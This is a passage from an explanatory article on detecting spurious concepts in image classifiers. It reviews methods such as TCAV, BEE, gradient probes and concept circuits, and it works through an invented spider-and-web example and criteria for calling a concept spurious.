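| C | Colour | blue-white veil |
| D | Diameter | large lesion |
| E | Evolving | crusty surface |

The last row shows that even an expert rule can be hard to turn into a list. "Evolving" means that a mole changes over time, which a single photograph cannot show. Its descriptions include "growing" and "changing", as well as visible signs such as crusts and bleeding.

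The researchers added signs of harmless moles and of other skin diseases, such as "regular border". The spurious list came mainly from problems that earlier studies had reported: hairs, band-aids, reddened skin, rulers, ink marks and dark corners in the picture. To compare neurons with these specialised terms, the researchers used a version of CLIP trained on pictures of skin lesions.

The network had learned several of the valid signs, including the blue-white veil and irregular streaks. But it also relied strongly on red skin and blue band-aids for the answer "other", and rulers were slightly more relevant to "melanoma" than to "other". Relying on red skin or band-aids could be dangerous because the network might miss a melanoma on reddened skin or next to a band-aid. The researchers later tried to correct this by deleting neurons and by retraining.

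Some entries on the two lists are similar. "Vascular skin" is on the spurious list, while "vascular lesion" and "vascular blush" are signs of conditions other than melanoma. Text similarity may not separate such entries reliably, so a doctor would need to look at the crops before calling the neuron spurious.

### Where the list comes from

Most classes have no equivalent of the ABCDE rule. One alternative is an ontology, a formal catalogue of concepts and the relations between them. Lee and colleagues suggest using large general ontologies, such as WordNet and ConceptNet, to check whether a model has learned the right concepts and relations. The type of relation matters when looking for bias. An investigator who collected everything that is "part of" a spider would get legs and an abdomen, but including things "close to" a spider would probably add the web.

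In *Integrating domain knowledge for enhanced concept model explainability in Plant Disease classification*, Amara, Samuel and König-Ries (2024) built an ontology of the typical colours, leaf shapes and symptoms of nine tomato diseases. They generated pictures of these concepts automatically and used TCAV to test a classifier of tomato leaves. For mosaic virus, the scores were high, at 0.97 for "yellow" and 0.90 for "mosaic patches". For damage by two-spotted spider mites, none of the listed concepts contributed significantly. Yet the classifier found 99% of the mite cases in the test set, and 87% of its "spider mite" predictions were correct.

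Amara and colleagues concluded that the classifier was using some other regularity in the data. Their suspicion is reasonable, but a list of valid concepts cannot show what that regularity is. The automatically created pictures may also have represented the mite symptoms poorly. The researchers argue that an ontology reduces personal bias because it can reflect a field's shared understanding, but they acknowledge that capturing everything experts know is difficult.

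Researchers who build concept bottleneck models often ask a language model for the list. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) sends GPT-4 two requests for each class, one for the most important features for recognising it and one for "the things most commonly seen around" it. The second request is unsuitable for listing valid concepts in a bias audit, because "web" is a good answer for "spider" but isn't part of the animal. The method also removes concepts that are not strongly active in the dataset's pictures. This makes sense when building a classifier, but in an audit it could remove "eight legs" when the legs were hard to see in the photographs.

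*Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) uses GPT-3 in place of medical experts, with similar prompts. It runs each prompt three times and combines the answers to reduce variation between runs.

Some of the resulting entries are plainly wrong. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) found "a Mohs hardness of 10", a measure used for minerals, in a list for recognising birds. Other lists for the same birds included "a trackpad or mouse" and many descriptions of birdsong, which no photograph can show. All of these entries had passed filters meant to remove bad ones. To avoid such errors, *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes first collecting reference knowledge about each class, then having the language model write its list from that alone.

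Missing concepts are harder to notice than absurd ones. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such omissions with pictures of fictional robots, for which they knew the correct list of concepts. A concept bottleneck model had to sort the robots into two types by their body parts. In one test, the list named only the six shapes of foot that appeared in the training pictures, although the test pictures had ten. The table shows the model's accuracy before and after the researchers corrected all its mistakes about which concepts were present.

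| List of concepts | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct list | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Four foot shapes missing | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |

With the incomplete list, the corrected model was right about only 77% of the robots with unlisted feet, compared with 92% of the rest. With the list from the language model, correcting the concepts made predictions worse, because it removed leaked information that they had relied on. In an audit, the list is separate from the model, so an omission does not change the model's accuracy and only prevents the investigator from recognising what the model uses.

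People also disagree about which entries are spurious. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, asked six computer science students to mark the spurious concepts in models that distinguished water birds from land birds, or cats from dogs. Average agreement was 98% for the birds and 82% for the cats and dogs when the concepts were image patches, but only 51% and 45% when they were words. This may be partly because a patch shows whether the model is using the bird or the water behind it, which a word such as "blue" does not show.

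Enouen and Galhotra also gave the task to a language model, GPT-3.5. Their instructions defined a concept as spurious if it was not a physical or anatomical attribute of the object and might be linked to the label only through a bias in the data. Under this rule, a web would probably be spurious for "spider", however useful it might be in practice. GPT-3.5 marked more concepts as spurious than the students did. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses a newer model, GPT-5-mini, to identify spurious concepts in CLIP. Using a language model saves work, but its assumptions then influence what counts as a bias.

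The prejudices of whoever writes the list carry over into the result. An author who regards a man's hand as a normal part of a screwdriver picture might list it as valid, and a model that works less well when women hold the tool would then pass the audit. An author who has never connected steel drums with skin colour would not think to list skin colour. The vision-language model also adds assumptions, because it determines which faces match the text "Indian person".

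### Neurons that match nothing

Relevant neurons that fit neither list need closer inspection. Starting with the most relevant, the investigator can view the crops that activate each neuron, name what the crops have in common, and add that name to the valid or the spurious list. Other methods look for unwanted concepts without a list.

In the ox audit, before writing the two lists, Dreyer and colleagues tried to label the model's neurons with more than 50 descriptions related to oxen, including "horns", "grazing", "pulling carts" and "Hinduism". Several relevant neurons matched none of them. The crops showed that one responded to Indian people, one to palm trees and one to watermarks, and all three concepts later appeared on the spurious list. No neuron matched the ox breeds Angus and Hereford, which may indicate a gap in the training data.

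Once a neuron has a name, the investigator can check which other classes depend on it, so finding one unlisted concept can expose problems in several classes. The neuron for Indian people was also highly relevant to "butcher shop", "scale" and "rickshaw", and the one for watermarks was also highly relevant to "Lakeland terrier", "bulletproof vest" and "safe".

Some unmatched neurons are not hidden biases. They may respond to abstract properties that nobody listed, such as a silvery grey texture. Others respond to several unrelated things, as *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) points out. If half of a neuron's crops show webs and half show bicycle wheels, their average may match neither description. To avoid such mixtures, an investigator can apply SemanticLens to sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons.

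Mixed and abstract neurons also make models harder to compare. VGG-16 had lower alignment scores than the larger ResNet models, partly because more of its neurons were hard to name. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a model is more biased.

Automatic naming can reduce the work. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to describe neurons in repeated rounds. It named one neuron "golfcart", while an earlier method, DEXTER, named it "tractor". This difference could matter in an audit, for example if the spurious list included tractors but not golf carts.

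A neuron that matches a valid entry can also hide a bias. One neuron in the ox analysis matched "long fur", which is on the valid list. Dreyer and colleagues traced its input to the layer below, found that it depended on a "grass" concept, and concluded that it responded to long-furred animals on green grass.

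## Finding unwanted concepts that nobody listed

TCAV tests only the concepts that an investigator supplies, so an investigator who never thinks to supply pictures of webs will not test for them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They considered an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis in X-rays. The model relies on a hospital tag printed on the images, which the engineer has no reason to suspect. Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, took part in the study.

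### An experiment with planted biases

The researchers planted the biases themselves, so they knew what a good explanation should reveal. Their models sorted hand X-rays by age group, knee X-rays by arthritis severity, and dog photographs by breed. For each biased model, they added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, two vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand data, for example, the X-rays of children just before puberty carried the tag "MGH".

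They then checked that the model had learned the signal. They took pictures that lacked the signal and that the model assigned to other classes, added the signal, and measured what fraction switched to the signal's class. This fraction was the model's reliance score. For example, if 90 of 100 X-rays switched to "pre-puberty" after the tag was added, the score was 0.9. A model counted as biased if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

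Three measures describe how useful an explanation is:

- **Known signal:** how closely the biased model's explanation matches the correct one when the signal is in the picture.
- **Unknown signal:** how similar the biased and normal models' explanations are for pictures without the signal. If they look alike, someone who doesn't know about the signal gets no warning.
- **False alarm:** how similar the two models' explanations are for pictures with the signal. If they look alike, people may blame the signal even when the model ignores it.

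For TCAV, the researchers used a statistical test to compare the models' concept scores. Their concepts for the hand X-rays were the signals and six parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, such as the wrist and certain finger joints.

TCAV revealed the bias when the tested concepts included the tag or the stripes. It struggled with the blur even when blur was a tested concept. When the researchers tested only parts of the hand, the scores of the biased and normal models did not differ significantly for any of the signals. Similarly, scores for "eight legs" and "round abdomen" might look normal in a spider classifier that relies on webs. A real investigator would have more difficulty than the researchers, who could compare the biased model with a normal one, because the investigator usually has only the suspect model.

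TCAV did at least avoid false alarms. The four heatmap methods in the study often highlighted the signal in models that ignored it.

ACE, the method of Ghorbani and colleagues, cuts pictures into segments and needs no concept pictures, but it does not fully solve the problem. Adebayo and colleagues found that its segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures they tried and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

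They also asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only one of the two groups knew that the model might rely on spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Biased model, not warned | Biased model, warned |
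|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the biased model. The warning may have made them more critical in general, since they also rated the normal model one point lower than people without a warning did. Among TCAV users, ratings of the two models differed by one point with or without the warning.

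These results are less encouraging than those of Achtibat and colleagues, whose participants usually noticed when a black border had affected a prediction. Those participants knew to look for the border.

### A reply to the experiment

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argued that explanations can contain information about a bias even if people can't see it. They replaced the human judge with a second classifier, which received an explanation and predicted whether it came from a biased or a normal model.

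The researchers used pictures of simple shapes and planted a small square, a stripe or random noise in them. For each signal, they trained 100 biased and 100 normal models. The judge learned to tell biased from normal models using the explanations of 70 of each, and the researchers tested it on the other 30 of each. The judge's accuracy is the explanation method's score, so a method that reveals nothing scores 0.5.

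Every method scored above 0.5. Heatmaps scored between 0.72 and 1.00, and lists of influential training pictures between 0.68 and 0.89. Concept explanations scored between 0.57 and 0.74 and ranked last in five of the six comparisons. These explanations came from a method that predicts concept labels from a network's activations, not from TCAV. In one of the two datasets, the judge could recognise a biased model from its heatmaps at least 98% of the time, even when the picture did not contain the signal and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that would have alerted a person.

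They also criticised the earlier measures as hard to interpret. In one of their checks, a perfect heatmap scored 1.000 on the known-signal measure, but one of pure noise scored 0.965.

The study's judge had learned from 140 models, half of which had the bias it was meant to detect. An investigator with one model and an unknown bias has no such examples. The study therefore supports the claim that the information exists, but it does not give the investigator a way to extract it.

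### Starting from a mistake

One way to avoid having to guess the unwanted concept in advance is to test many concepts at once and use the model's mistakes to identify the important ones. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou built a library of 170 concepts for this purpose in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022). The library covered objects, settings such as "snow", textures such as "stripes", and image qualities such as "blurriness". They trained a CAV for each concept and kept the 168 that passed an accuracy check.

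One algorithm takes a misclassified picture and searches for a small set of concepts that would correct the network's answer if they were added to or removed from its activations. In one example, a network mistook a zebra for an African hunting dog. Adding "stripes" or removing "polka dots" would make the correct answer more likely. The algorithm cannot add a concept that is already present, or more of a concept than any training picture contained.

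To test the method, Abid and colleagues trained models on animal pictures in which one class always appeared with the same object or background, such as dogs in snow. They report that the method could identify the spurious correlation from a single mistake by the model. Investigators no longer have to suspect snow beforehand, but the concept library must still include it.

Vitry and colleagues also remove the need for a concept library. They use non-negative factorisation to extract candidate concepts, then use the model's errors to decide which ones look suspicious. Their method needs images with ordinary class labels, but no labels for possible biases.

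The idea is easiest to see with the spider classifier. When it misses a spider on a kitchen wall, the legs are probably visible and the web is missing. When it calls a beetle a spider, there are no spider legs in the picture, so something else, such as a web, probably raised the score. Correcting the missed spider should therefore add "web" to the activations, and correcting the false alarm should remove it. The calculation has six steps:

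1. For each class, take crops from the pictures that the model assigns to it and factorise their activations into about ten concepts.
2. Collect the model's missed cases and false alarms for the class.
3. For each error, compute the gradient of the loss *L*, which measures how wrong the answer is, and take one step that reduces it: *a*′ = *a* − *d*∇*L*. Here *a* is the list of activations and *d* is the size of the step. Only the activations change, not the model's weights. Set any negative activations to zero.
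4. Work out which concepts are active in *a* and in *a*′. A concept counts as active if its amount is above zero.
5. For missed cases, subtract the share of pictures in which the concept was active before the step from the share after it. For false alarms, subtract the share after from the share before. The average of the two differences is the bias score.
6. Flag every concept with a score above 0.55.

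The invented spider classifier misses 1% of spiders with a web and 60% of those without one, which is 9 and 60 spiders in a test set of 900 with webs and 100 without. Suppose it also calls 15 beetles spiders, 12 of them in webs. The correcting step might then have these effects:

| Concept | Active in the 69 missed spiders, before → after | Active in the 15 false alarms, before → after | Bias score |
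|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 9 → 59 | 12 → 3 | (0.72 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.66 |
| Eight legs | 50 → 57 | 3 → 2 | (0.10 + 0.07) / 2 = 0.08 |

The method flags the web but not the legs. This result depends on the missed spiders having visible legs. If the model mostly missed spiders with folded legs, the correcting step would add "eight legs" to them and raise the score of a legitimate concept.

### Results of the gradient probe

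Vitry and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, each with a known bias in 95% of the training pictures.

In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the bias is that each digit has its own colour. The flagged concepts matched the colours well and correlated clearly more strongly with the colour labels than the other concepts did. But the method never flagged a concept for the digit nine, which was grey, perhaps because the network treated grey as the default.

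The researchers also trained models on digits with no link to colour. The method still flagged an average of 1.4 or 2.1 concepts in these models, depending on the test pictures, compared with 2.7 to 5.7 in the biased ones. No concept in the unbiased models scored above 0.7. A higher threshold would therefore have removed these false alarms, but it would also have missed some real biases.

The method worked best on Waterbirds, where the bias is the background. It flagged about four concepts per model. For concepts with scores above 0.55, background filled on average more than 80% of the crops that activated them most. A separate image classifier gave the most common concepts labels such as "bamboo" for land birds and "wave" and "sea" for water birds. A rarer concept, autumn leaves, appeared in about half of the runs. Its crops occasionally included a bird's wing with a leaf-like pattern, so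 even a good match may not be pure background.

The results for CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, are harder to judge. The model had to recognise blond hair, and the planted bias was gender. The flagged concepts included long hair, lips, eye make-up and dark backgrounds. On average, they correlated only slightly more with gender than the other concepts did (0.16 versus 0.12). Suppressing them improved accuracy for the group on which the model performed worst, so they may still contribute to the bias.

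The method needs enough errors to compare, and an accurate model may not make enough. Vitry and colleagues also found the scores less reliable when the test pictures shared the model's bias, because the model then missed fewer cases that lacked the usual cue and raised fewer false alarms on pictures that contained it. Some of the pictures must contain the cue, since factorisation cannot produce a "web" concept from pictures without webs.

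### Reading the classifier's weights

Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, look for biases in the weights of a classifier, so they don't need any errors. Their method, BEE, uses CLIP's ability to represent pictures and text as vectors in the same space:

1. Add one new layer on top of CLIP, with a weight vector for each class. Set each vector to CLIP's text vector for the name of the class, such as "spider".
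2. Train this layer on labelled pictures. The weight vector for "spider" moves away from the name and towards whatever separates spiders from the other classes in the data, which may include webs.
3. Caption the training pictures automatically and extract short phrases from the captions. Remove words that name a class or a close relative of it, using a language model, the WordNet catalogue or both. The phrases that remain are "class-neutral".
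4. Compare the text vector of each phrase with the trained weight vectors, and rank the phrases for each class.
5. Keep the phrases at the top of the ranking. To find the cut-off, draw a straight line from the highest score to the lowest and cut where the curve of scores falls furthest below it.

The score of a concept *c* for a class *k* is

*s*(*k*, *c*) = *w*ₖ · *M*(*c*) − min [*w*ⱼ · *M*(*c*)]

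where *w*ₖ is the trained weight vector of the class, *M*(*c*) is the text vector of the concept, and the minimum runs over all classes *j*. A concept scores high if it is much closer to this class than to the class it fits least. Here is an invented example with three classes:

| Concept | Spider | Beetle | Butterfly | Score for "spider" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
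| Window frame | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Leaf | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The formula works well here because "leaf" is close to all three classes. With 1,000 classes, a concept shared by hundreds of them could still score high if one class was far from it.

The score uses only the trained weights, so it also does not measure how much training changed them. CLIP may have linked firefighters with fire trucks before the new training, in which case "firefighter" would rank high even if that training had added nothing. An investigator could check this by computing the same score with the starting weights. Păduraru and colleagues believe that most of the links come from the new data, because the concepts they found also misled models trained on ImageNet without CLIP.

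### What BEE found in ImageNet

For ImageNet, BEE linked "fire truck" with firefighters, "crossword" with reading a newspaper, and "American lobster" with shrimp and pasta. To test these links, the researchers generated images of an unrelated animal with and without the linked concept. They made 1,000 images for each prompt and checked by hand that the images matched it.

| Animal | Added concept | Correct without it | Correct with it | Wrong answer it produced |
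|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firefighters | 100% | 5.3% | Fire truck, 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | Crossword, 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |

An increase in how often the model gives the expected wrong answer is better evidence than a drop in accuracy, because any large extra object can distract a classifier. The firefighter result is very strong by this standard. Adding shrimp and pasta to images of Bernese mountain dogs lowered the model's accuracy by 89 percentage points, but "lobster" answers rose by less than half that amount.

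In a smaller check with another image generator, the classifier correctly labeled all 20 pictures of a peafowl, but only 10 of the 20 that also showed a firefighter. It labeled the other 10 "fire truck". The researchers report similar results for real news photographs.

Other ImageNet classifiers varied widely in accuracy on the peafowl pictures with firefighters. AlexNet, an early network, recognised 4.6% of the birds, while two versions of ResNet50 recognised 30.1% and 80.1%. Two versions of ViT-H/14, a much larger network, recognised more than 99%. A link in the training data can therefore cause errors in many models but not all.

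BEE's rankings also include concepts that don't normally accompany the class. Crochet squares, which resemble a crossword grid, ranked high for "crossword", and the list for "coffeemaker" included kettles and vases. "Osprey", another bird of prey, ranked near the top for "bald eagle". Such entries may point to real confusions, but they don't show that the objects appear together in the training pictures.

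The method also works on text. In medical notes about chest X-rays, it linked the phrase "chest examination" with the label "no finding". When the researchers added this phrase to every note, the classifier's accuracy on notes that did report a finding fell by 2.2 percentage points.

### Strong influence but rare appearance

Chen and colleagues look for unwanted concepts inside vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into patches and combine information from all of them. They first break the network's activations into sparse features. Then they choose the feature in a late layer that most influences a class's score and examine the earlier features that feed into it.

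The researchers need two numbers for each earlier feature. The first is the strength of its link to the late feature, calculated from the trained weights as the dot product of the direction in which the earlier feature writes and the direction that the late feature reads. The second is the frequency of the link, which is how often both features are active in the same picture. They measure this on pictures of the class from ImageNet and two other collections, to reduce the influence of any one collection's peculiarities.

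They flag a feature as spurious if its link is strong but rare, reasoning that a real part of an object should appear in most pictures of it. They call features with strong and frequent links "causal", and those with weak but frequent links "non-discriminative", because other classes probably share them.

Chen and colleagues show results for two ImageNet classes. For "freight car", the method flagged graffiti. For "hummingbird", it flagged the bird feeder, the same feature that led four other classifiers to predict "hummingbird" for images without one. Both results agree with earlier work, but two classes are too few to estimate how often the method is right.

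This method could wrongly flag a feature for at least two reasons. First, a legitimate feature may be rare. A black widow's red hourglass mark is on its underside, so many photographs don't show it, yet it is excellent evidence. Second, the link may have no real effect. Chen and colleagues note that the weights can link two features strongly even though they are rarely active together, because many features share a pathway through the network. They reduce this problem by multiplying each weight by how often the two features are active together. Even so, an investigator should switch a flagged feature off and see whether the class score changes.

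### When every spider has a web

The three methods need different things, so they would miss the web in different situations.

| Method | What it needs | When it would miss the web |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient probe | Class labels, enough errors, and pictures that show webs | Few missed spiders without a web |
| BEE | A model that represents pictures and text in the same space, and captions | Captions that don't mention webs, or a filter that removes the word |
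| Concept circuits | Sparse features, and pictures of the class from several sources | Webs in most of the spider pictures |

The hardest case is a collection of pictures in which every spider is in a web. The pictures then contain no evidence that a spider can exist without a web, and "web" predicts the label as well as "eight legs" does.

The gradient probe would fail here because its bias score couldn't reach the threshold of 0.55. If the web is already active in every missed spider, the correcting step can't add it, so the difference for missed cases is at most 0. Even if the step removed the web from every false alarm, the score would be only (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5. An investigator could still look at the two differences separately if the collection contained some beetles in webs.

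Concept circuits would be more misleading. The method would label the web "causal" because the link between web and spider would be strong and frequent. It would probably do the same in the invented training set, where 90% of the spiders have webs. Adding photographs of spiders on walls and floors would help only if webs became rare in the combined collection.

BEE has the best chance of finding the unwanted concept, because it does not need pictures of spiders without webs. Păduraru and colleagues tested a similar case by removing the exceptions from Waterbirds, so that every training picture showed a bird on its usual background. They then trained a classifier with a penalty for using the concepts that BEE had found. Its accuracy on its worst group was 57.9%, compared with 43.2% for ordinary training and 46.6% with a penalty on randomly chosen class-neutral concepts. On CelebA, the same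 procedure raised worst-group accuracy only from 9.6% to 10.4%.

BEE can do this because it gets outside knowledge from its filter, which treats "forest" as separate from the meaning of "land bird". The filter can also hide a bias. In a classifier of spiders and beetles, it would probably keep the word "web". But its WordNet step removes any word that appears in a class name, and ImageNet has a class called "spider web", so in an ImageNet classifier BEE would delete "web" before ranking any concepts.

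## Telling a spurious concept from a legitimate one

An investigator who finds that a classifier uses the concept "web" to recognise spiders still has to decide whether it should. Researchers define "spurious" in several ways, and "web" is spurious under some definitions but not others.

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal but arises by chance or because a third factor affects both variables. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that machine-learning researchers rarely rely on this definition. Bell and Wang identify four other reasons researchers give for objecting to a correlation: it is irrelevant to the task, it would not hold for new data, a person would not use it for the same task, or it could cause harm.

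All four objections apply to the pneumonia detector that relied on hospital markers in X-rays. The marker has nothing to do with the lungs, its position differs between hospitals, no doctor would diagnose pneumonia from it, and a wrong diagnosis can hurt a patient.

### Five criteria applied to the web

The simplest criterion is whether the concept is part of the object. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, call a feature "core" if it belongs to the object, like an otter's fur. They call a feature spurious if the object can appear without it and the feature can appear in pictures of other classes. By this standard, the web is spurious for every kind of spider. The criterion is easy to apply, and Wang and colleagues suggest automating it by having a program outline the object and counting any feature whose heatmap lies mostly outside the outline as spurious. However,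 the criterion doesn't distinguish a web that the spider built from a window frame that happens to be behind the spider.

Adebayo and colleagues separate these two cases by defining a spurious signal as one that predicts the label but has "no meaningful connection" to the process that produces the data. A hospital tag on an X-ray of a hand, for example, has no clinical bearing on the patient's age. A web, however, is connected to spiders because spiders make webs. Adebayo and colleagues add that the decision ultimately requires expert knowledge. An expert on spiders would give different answers for different species. Orb-weavers, such as garden spiders, build the familiar wheel-shaped web and often sit in it. Tarantulas and most wolf spiders do not catch prey in webs. Many tarantulas use their silk to line a burrow, and wolf spiders usually hunt on the ground. A web is therefore fair evidence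 for an orb-weaver but poor evidence for a tarantula or a wolf spider.

Causality alone does not separate a legitimate concept, such as a spider's legs, from a doubtful one, such as its web. According to Bell and Wang, a popular view is that a relationship is causal if changing one variable also changes the other. Both concepts fail this test, because a spider that loses its web or a leg is still a spider. The causal link runs in the opposite direction, since being an orb-weaver leads an animal both to grow eight legs and to build a web.

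Whether a concept is spurious also depends on what the label means. In *SpiderNets*, adults who were afraid of spiders rated how much fear they felt at each of 313 pictures, some of which showed only cobwebs. The label is a viewer's reaction to the whole picture. Adding a cobweb could change that reaction, so cobwebs might be a legitimate concept for a model to use when predicting fear.

Under a fourth criterion, a link is spurious if its strength changes between the settings where people use the model. This criterion can contradict the causal definition. In Bell and Wang's example, the tidal range correlates with the brightness of the night because both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious, but it is stable enough to help predict the tides. The web is the reverse case, with a real causal link whose strength varies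 from place to place.

The last criterion is harm. Missing a few spiders without webs does little damage in an app that sorts holiday photographs, but it could be dangerous in one that people use to find out whether the spider in their shoe is a black widow. Relying on a stable correlation can also be unfair. Wang and colleagues examined a classifier that labelled photographs of faces by gender and found that a suit and tie counted towards "male" and the colour pink towards "female". Even if these links held almost everywhere, the classifier would treat people differently according to how they dress.

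ImageNet has separate classes for garden spiders, wolf spiders and spider webs. The table shows how the concept "web" would be classified under each criterion for these three classes.

| A concept is spurious if… | Garden spider | Wolf spider | Spider web |
|---|---|---|---|
| it is not part of the object | Spurious | Spurious | Legitimate |
| it has no meaningful connection to how the data arise | Legitimate | Usually spurious | Legitimate |
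| changing it would not change the label | Spurious | Spurious | Legitimate |
| its link with the label is unstable | Depends on the settings | Depends on the settings | Legitimate |
| using it causes harm | Depends on the use | Depends on the use | Legitimate |

### How much evidence a web provides

Instability is the easiest of these criteria to express in numbers. Suppose that 80% of the spider pictures in a training set show a web, compared with 2% of the other pictures. The likelihood ratio is 80/2, or 40. Indoors, where old cobwebs hang in corners whatever else is in the picture, the shares might be 10% and 8%, which gives a ratio of 1.25.

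| Setting | Spider pictures with a web | Other pictures with a web | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training collection | 80% | 2% | 40 |
| Indoors | 10% | 8% | 1.25 |

If half of the pictures show spiders, the odds of a spider are 1 to 1 before anyone looks for a web. Seeing a web multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio. In the training collection, the odds become 40 to 1, a probability of 97.6%. Indoors, they become 1.25 to 1, or 55.6%, barely above the original 50%.

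The lack of a web is also evidence. In the training collection, 20% of spider pictures and 98% of the others have no web, so the likelihood ratio for "no web" is 0.20, and the odds of a spider fall to about a fifth of what they were. In indoor pictures, the corresponding figures are 90% and 92%, so the ratio is 0.98 and the odds hardly change.

A classifier that has learned the training ratios will apply them indoors too. Suppose the animal's body provides separate evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 5 for a spider whose legs are partly hidden and 0.1 for a beetle. If the two kinds of evidence are independent given the label, their ratios multiply.

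| Indoor picture | Ratio from the body | Probability of "spider", training ratios | Probability of "spider", indoor ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider on a bare wall | 5 | 51% | 83% |
| Beetle under a cobweb | 0.1 | 80% | 11% |

With the training ratios, the classifier has low confidence in its answer for the spider and labels the beetle a spider with fairly high confidence. If people used the classifier only in places that resembled the training collection, relying on the web would improve its answers. An investigator therefore can't use this criterion to judge whether the web is spurious without knowing where people will use the classifier.

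Some background information can help a classifier use the web correctly. *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features* formally distinguishes primary, contextual and irrelevant features. When lighting varies between pictures, for instance, local properties of the image are primary, the lighting is contextual, and solar flares are irrelevant. In the spider example, the room could be contextual. If spiders are equally common in indoor and outdoor pictures, knowing that a picture was taken indoors does not help to predict whether it contains a spider, but it does help to determine how much weight to give the web. Removing every background concept would take this information away from the model.

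*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proposes keeping unstable features and re-estimating how useful they are in each new setting, even without labelled pictures from that setting. The method first trains a predictor on stable features only. In the new setting, this predictor assigns provisional labels, which contain errors but should be about as reliable as before. The method then uses these labels to refit the part of the model that relies on the unstable features.

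Suppose a predictor based on legs is right about 90% of spiders and 90% of other subjects, and its errors are unrelated to webs. Given 1,000 indoor pictures, half of them of spiders, it labels 500 as "spider", 450 of them correctly. On average, 49 of these 500 pictures (9.8%) show a web, compared with 41 of the other 500 (8.2%). The estimated likelihood ratio is 1.2, close to the true value of 1.25 and far from the 40 in the training data. Labelling errors pull the estimate towards 1, so the same calculation on pictures like the training collection would give 7.4 instead of 40. In this example, the simple estimate would therefore understate the value of a useful cue without making a useless cue look useful.

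Enouen and Galhotra also note that an expert may want to keep a "spurious" concept as useful context if it is known to work well in practice.

### Testing the web and the spider separately

Whichever criterion an investigator chooses, it helps to know how the model uses the concept. Finding out takes four kinds of picture: a spider in a web, a spider without a web, a web without a spider, and neither. The first column below uses the invented figures from the earlier sections. The other two columns describe hypothetical classifiers that do equally well on spiders in webs.

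| Picture | Relies on the web | Uses the web as a hint | Accepts either cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider in a web | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Spider without a web | 40% | 93% | 96% |
| Web without a spider | 60% | 2% | 85% |
| Neither | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

*Share of pictures that each classifier labels "spider" (invented figures)*

Removing the web lowers the first classifier's result by 59 percentage points, the second's by 6 and the third's by 3. This test alone understates how much the third classifier relies on webs. Either cue is enough for that classifier, so it labels 85% of webs without a spider as "spider". Testing only empty webs can also mislead, because a classifier that needs both cues would ignore them but miss every spider without a web. Pictures with neither cue provide a baseline, since a model that labelled every leafy background "spider" would also appear to react to a web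 among leaves.

Many people would accept how the second classifier uses the web. The web makes it slightly more likely to recognise a real spider but almost never makes it detect one that isn't there. *Spurious Features Everywhere* makes a similar distinction. It calls a feature correlated if it often appears with the class but does not guarantee that the class is present, and spurious if the classifier also uses it. A spurious feature is harmful only if it can, by itself, make the classifier predict the class when the object is absent. The paper points out that people also use context to recognise objects.

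One kind of harmful feature causes a spurious class extension, in which the model applies a label to pictures outside the class, such as labeling an empty bird feeder "hummingbird". A feeder is clearly visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird training pictures and partly visible in another 15%, so a feature can cause this error without appearing in most of a class's pictures.

A spurious shared feature appears in two classes but more often in one of them. Jets of water appear in ImageNet's pictures of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so classifiers label many fountains "fireboat". The same feature can cause both class extension and shared-feature errors. The classifiers also labelled pictures of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" is one of ImageNet's classes. The spider classifier would show class extension if it labelled an empty web "spider",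 and a shared-feature error if it labelled a beetle in a web "spider".

### Real photographs that show only the feature

*Spurious Features Everywhere* introduces the Spurious ImageNet test set to measure such errors. For each of 100 spurious features, it has 75 real photographs that show the feature without the object, such as graffiti without a freight car or a bird feeder without a hummingbird. The photographs come from a search of nine million pictures for those that most strongly activated each feature. Two people had to agree that a picture showed the feature but not the object, and at least two of four classifiers still had to predict the object's class.

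The score for each class is an AUC, as in the ox test by Dreyer and colleagues, and compares real pictures of the class with pictures showing only the feature. A model that does not depend on the feature should score close to 1. These are average scores for some of the models available in 2023:

| Model | Training | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
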